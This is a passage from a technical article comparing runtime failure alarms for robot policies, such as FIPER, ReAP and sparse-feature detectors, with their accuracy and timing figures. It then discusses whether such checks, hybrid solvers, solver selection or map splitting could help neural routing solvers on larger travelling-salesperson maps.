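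Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks, including stacking blocks, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. Balanced accuracy in the table averages the share of failed runs that set off the alarm and the share of successful runs that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The last column shows how much of the time limit had passed when the alarm first went off, counting only the failures each method caught.

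| Method | Balanced accuracy | First alarm |
|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans (distance from familiar observations) | 0.61 | 9% |
| logpZO (likelihood of the observation) | 0.69 | 35% |
| RND-A (unfamiliar actions) | 0.62 | 34% |
| STAC (disagreement between successive plans) | 0.68 | 42% |
| FIPER's novelty score alone | 0.67 | 18% |
| FIPER's entropy score alone | 0.74 | 25% |
| FIPER, both scores | 0.78 | 30% |

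FIPER is the most accurate, and its alarms come earlier than those of the three baselines that distinguish failed runs from successful ones reasonably well. PCA-kmeans is earlier still, mainly because it raises an alarm in about three-quarters of successful runs. The last column measures the time from the start of the run to the alarm, not how long before the robot's mistake the alarm came. Römer and colleagues also chose each method's window length and threshold type by its results on these same tasks, which probably makes all the methods look better than they would on new ones.

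FIPER's 0.78 comes from catching 91% of failures while raising false alarms in 35% of successful runs. If one run in ten fails, fewer than a quarter of the runs that trigger an alarm will be failures. These figures are for a version that sets a separate threshold for each moment of the run and has no guaranteed limit on false alarms. A version with a guaranteed limit raised false alarms in 16% of successful runs but caught only 72% of failures. The 16% still exceeds the intended maximum of 10%, probably because the test included successful runs under changed conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

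### Why novelty is not failure

A policy can often handle a situation it has never seen. In the task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, FIPER's novelty score alone raised its first alarm after 2% of the time limit and had a balanced accuracy of 0.55. It reacted to changes in the block that the policy could often handle. Also requiring high entropy raised the balanced accuracy to 0.71. Across all five tasks, an alarm triggered by either score caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successful runs.

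An alarm that requires both scores may instead miss failures where the policy is confidently wrong or the situation is familiar.

Later tests suggest that FIPER's accuracy carries over to larger robot policies better than its ability to raise alarms early. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, ran FIPER on four such policies in simulation. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.87 for three policies and 0.60 for the fourth. Its first alarm came, on average, 49 to 81% of the way through a failed run, depending on the policy, with missed failures counted as 100%. Their own method, ReAP, also predicts what the robot will see after its next planned movements. Its average accuracy was 0.80, only slightly above FIPER's 0.77, but its average alarm came at 41% of the run, compared with 60% for FIPER. Unlike FIPER, ReAP has to learn from failed runs.

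Computation time also matters for an alarm that runs all the time. In the timing test, the robot policy took 67 milliseconds to choose its movements. Adding FIPER raised this to 225 milliseconds because FIPER has to sample many possible plans. An alarm that only read numbers the policy had already computed added no measurable time.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, based an alarm on internal features with names such as "gripper closing next". The alarm caught 99% of one simulated policy's failures, but the median alarm came 10 steps after the failure had begun, so it was detecting failures rather than predicting them. An alarm based on all the raw activations had nearly the same AUROC (0.988 against 0.991), so the names helped mainly with explanation. The explanations were unreliable too, as the automatic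 notes gave the right type of failure for only 15 of 48 failed runs of another policy. On a physical robot, the main version scored 0.70 and 0.60 on two tasks, but there were so few runs that these scores could be due to chance.

### From robots to routes

Combining novelty with a second sign could work for routing too, but FIPER's two scores would probably need changes. If the familiar runs all have 100 cities, every 1,000-city map is likely to count as novel, so the alarm would depend entirely on entropy. But entropy also rises when several nearby cities are about equally good choices, which happens more often on crowded maps and does little harm. Someone would have to set the thresholds using good routes at 1,000 cities, which would require reference answers for perhaps a hundred maps.

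An early warning is also much less useful in routing than in robotics, because a robot can break something before its run ends, while a bad route does no harm until a vehicle sets off. The user can let the network finish, compute a second route with a quick heuristic and keep the shorter of the two. This takes a few seconds and guarantees a route no longer than the heuristic's, which an internal alarm cannot do.

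For breadth-first search, a program can detect exactly when a network starts marking nodes too early, without looking at its internals. The program checks whether each newly marked node has a neighbour that was marked at an earlier step. Suppose the network makes its first early mark at step t. If the node had such a neighbour, the neighbour would be within t − 1 steps of the source and the node within t steps, so the mark would not be early. The first early mark therefore always fails the check. Checking takes about as much work as breadth-first search itself, so in practice it would be simpler to use the ordinary algorithm.

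### Handing the problem to another solver

*HyCO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a check into a routing solver. A network such as POMO or LEHD starts the route, and a *diffusion model*, which generates a whole route at once by refining random noise, takes over when either of two signals exceeds its threshold. One signal is the entropy of the first network's choice of next city, and the other is how much the two models disagree about that choice. Both signals are computed from the solvers' output probabilities rather than from hidden vectors or features of the map.

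On 500-city maps, HyCO reduced the gap from 15.6% to 3.6% for a POMO model trained on 200 cities, but only from 1.64% to 1.57% for LEHD. These results don't show that the signals can detect a failing route, because HyCO switched to the diffusion model after an average of only 6 of the 500 moves. With POMO, the final route was one of the diffusion model's proposals on 127 of 128 maps. With LEHD, every entropy threshold tested gave a gap between 1.57% and 1.67%, so the timing of the switch hardly mattered. Much of POMO's improvement may come from switching to the diffusion model, which had trained on 500-city maps.

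Other recent work chooses a solver before the run starts. Gao, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Solver Selection for Combinatorial Optimization*, trained a network to choose among seven neural solvers using the city coordinates and the number of cities. On practical maps with up to 1,002 cities, the best single solver had an average gap of 1.95%. Choosing one solver per map reduced this to 1.33%, and running the two most promising ones reduced it to 1.07%. Choosing the best solver for every map would have given 0.89%. The selector can also run extra solvers only on maps where its confidence is low. For future work, Gao and colleagues suggest also giving the selector information from inside the solvers.

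*Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uses coordinates, but to choose among five classical solvers. The selector outperformed the best single solver, most clearly when each solver had only 10 seconds. Nobody appears to have published a selector that uses a neural solver's internals to decide when a classical solver should take over.

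A classical solver is usually the safer fallback for travelling salesperson problems. *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers* (2025) found that classical methods still perform best on these problems and hold up well across different layouts. But on one set of vehicle routing problems, neural models trained on matching data beat the classical solver HGS under a realistic time limit. *FrontierCO* (2025) found that removing the neural part from two hybrid solvers made them worse, but even the full versions were far behind the best classical solvers.

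### Splitting the problem

If no other solver is fast enough, the user can divide a 1,000-city map into pieces of about 100 cities and solve each with the original network. Each piece should be enlarged to fill the square used in training, or the cities will still be too crowded. The gap within the pieces may then be close to the gap at 100 cities, but joining the pieces adds distance at the borders, so the test has to measure the complete route.

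Splitting a finished route is safer. The network can take 100 consecutive stops, keep the first and last in place, and look for a better order for the rest. If the user accepts only shorter orders, the route can never get longer. Both methods reduce the number of stops the network handles at once but leave their layout much as it was, so a network that fails on village maps of 100 stops will probably fail on the pieces too.
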